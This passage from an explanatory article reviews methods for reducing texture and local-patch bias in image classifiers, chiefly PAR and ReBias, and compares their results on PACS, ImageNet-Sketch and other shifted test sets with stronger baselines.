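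Let *E* be the main network's error, *E*ₚ the side classifier's error at position *p*, and *P* the number of positions. The two objectives are

main network: minimise *E* − (λ/*P*) Σₚ *E*ₚ

side classifier: minimise (λ/*P*) Σₚ *E*ₚ.

The minus sign rewards the early layer for features that the side classifier cannot use to predict the class. If green pixels predict "frog", the side classifier learns this, and the penalty pushes the early layer to suppress the cue. The penalty does not affect information that appears only when later layers combine several positions. The side classifier is a 1 by 1 convolution, and the program reverses the sign of its gradient before passing it to the early layer. Training adds the penalty only once the network classifies well.

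PAR penalises much smaller patches than BagNet-33 uses. In AlexNet, used in the main experiments, a first-layer unit covers 11 by 11 pixels. Later layers can still combine a few neighbouring units to detect a 30-pixel patch of fur, and PAR does not discourage the network from relying on it. Wang and colleagues also tried a side classifier that combines 3 by 3 positions, one with three layers, and one attached to the second layer, where a unit covers 51 by 51 pixels. None was consistently better than the basic version.

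They tested PAR on PACS, a dataset of seven classes shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The network trains on three styles and classifies pictures in the fourth. PAR raised AlexNet's accuracy on sketches from 54.0% to 62.6%, or to 64.1% with the second-layer version. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 67.1% on cartoons, but only from 87.7% to 88.6% on photographs. The larger gain on sketches is expected, because they are the only style without colour, which is a very local cue.

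### ImageNet-Sketch

Because PACS is small, Wang and colleagues also built ImageNet-Sketch, with about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and removed wrong results by hand. When too few pictures remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reused what appears to be this dataset of line drawings, but excluded mirrored duplicates, completely black pictures and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class.

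AlexNet classified 12.0% of the sketches correctly, and five further epochs with PAR raised this to 13.1%. After the training with PAR, the network correctly classified 1,617 sketches that it had previously got wrong, but misclassified 1,098 that it had previously got right. The corrected sketches included a stethoscope that AlexNet had labelled a hook and an Afghan hound that it had labelled a mop. These examples fit the idea that PAR reduced reliance on local patterns, but Wang and colleagues picked them out afterwards, and further training of any kind would have changed some answers.

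### Comparison with stronger baselines

PAR's advantage nearly disappears against methods that use the same data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). On PACS, a network that also learned to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the pictures averaged 73.4%, compared with 73.1% for PAR and 73.5% for its best variant. On the sketches alone, the jigsaw method beat every version of PAR.

Newer networks improve accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch far more than PAR did. The ResNet and ConvNeXt figures below come from *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* (2023). *Top-GAP* (2024) trains networks without a local adversary and assumes how much of the image the object fills.

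| Network and training | Top-1 on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 12.0% |
| AlexNet, PAR | 13.1% |
| AlexNet, jigsaw puzzles and augmentation | 14.7% |
| AlexNet, PAR and augmentation | 14.9% |
| ResNet | 16.8% |
| ResNet, baseline in *Top-GAP* | 20.6% |
| ResNet, *Top-GAP* | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 38.2% |

One could still apply PAR to a stronger network such as ConvNeXt, but the published gain of one point on AlexNet isn't evidence that it would help ConvNeXt.

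Training on stylised pictures similarly outperformed ReBias on ImageNet-C in the ReBias paper's own comparison. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on the full ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7% by changing only the batch normalisation statistics. On ImageNet-A, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports an error of 14.8% for EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network. The ReBias experiments covered fewer classes, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but these results show that other approaches can produce larger gains.

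Random variation is another concern. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) trained networks repeatedly with several methods for reducing texture bias. Accuracy on altered pictures varied widely between runs, and even between epochs of the same run, so picking the epoch that scored best on the test pictures could make a method look much better than it was. None of the methods beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin. The study did not include ReBias or PAR, but by its standards, three runs of ReBias and a one-point gain for PAR would probably not be enough to show that either method works.

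Neither method seems to have a direct successor from 2025 or 2026, and recent work on the same problem uses different approaches. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) changes the style of the training images. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) searches a trained network for a less biased subset of its weights and still uses coloured digits as one of its tests.

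### When the local evidence is valid

Training against a patch-limited model penalizes useful local clues along with shortcuts. PAR misclassified three sketches of keyboards, two of them with missing keys, as crossword puzzles. The overall grids look alike, and the details of the keys would have helped distinguish them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can lower accuracy on ordinary pictures when local patterns identify the class. In the retinal photographs discussed earlier, a tiny lesion can be the correct basis for a diagnosis, and a penalty on local evidence would work against detecting it.

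Training only on stylised pictures also lowered ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on photographs, from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both stylised pictures and photographs, then fine-tuning on photographs, gave 76.7%, so a network can learn from pictures that lack useful textures and still use texture where it helps.

### Choosing the patch size

The opponent's receptive field determines which cues the training discourages. Bahng and colleagues say a good opponent should capture the shortcut but not the cues that define the class. A small receptive field meets both requirements for coloured digits, because colour is visible in one pixel and the shape of a digit is not. In photographs, patch size rarely separates the two so cleanly. An 11-pixel patch may be too small to show that a background is a swamp, while a 43-pixel patch can contain a whole frog if the frog is far away.

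*Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021) trains a network without labels to embed a picture differently from images assembled out of patches, which keep local content but lose the overall arrangement. It compared different patch sizes, and larger patches generally helped more on sketches from 100 ImageNet classes. The paper suggests that larger patches keep the network from learning local features that photographs share but sketches lack. The pattern was different for ordinary photographs, so a developer who tunes the patch size on them may choose the wrong size for sketches.

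### Gains on one kind of change

Models that improve on one altered test set often don't improve on another. In the ReBias comparison, stylised training raised ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted pictures by 6.9 points but slightly lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A. EfficientNet-L2, which did well on ImageNet-A, had an error of 29.2% on a separate collection of realistic pictures, compared with 11.6% on ImageNet.

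A stronger preference for shape does not reliably indicate general robustness either. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that pre-training on edge drawings increased the preference for shape but did not consistently improve performance on corrupted images. Training on stylised images did improve it, possibly because they add variety to the training data.

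In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. Versions with a stronger preference for shape tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs, and this preference could not predict performance across all the tests. Results on many of the altered image sets were correlated, but Stylized-ImageNet was an exception, so performance on it is a poor guide to performance on sketches or noisy images.

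These tests also don't show whether a network has learned to use global structure or just different local cues. Measuring the Configural Shape Score of networks trained with ReBias or PAR would test this more directly, because both pictures in each pair contain the same tiles.
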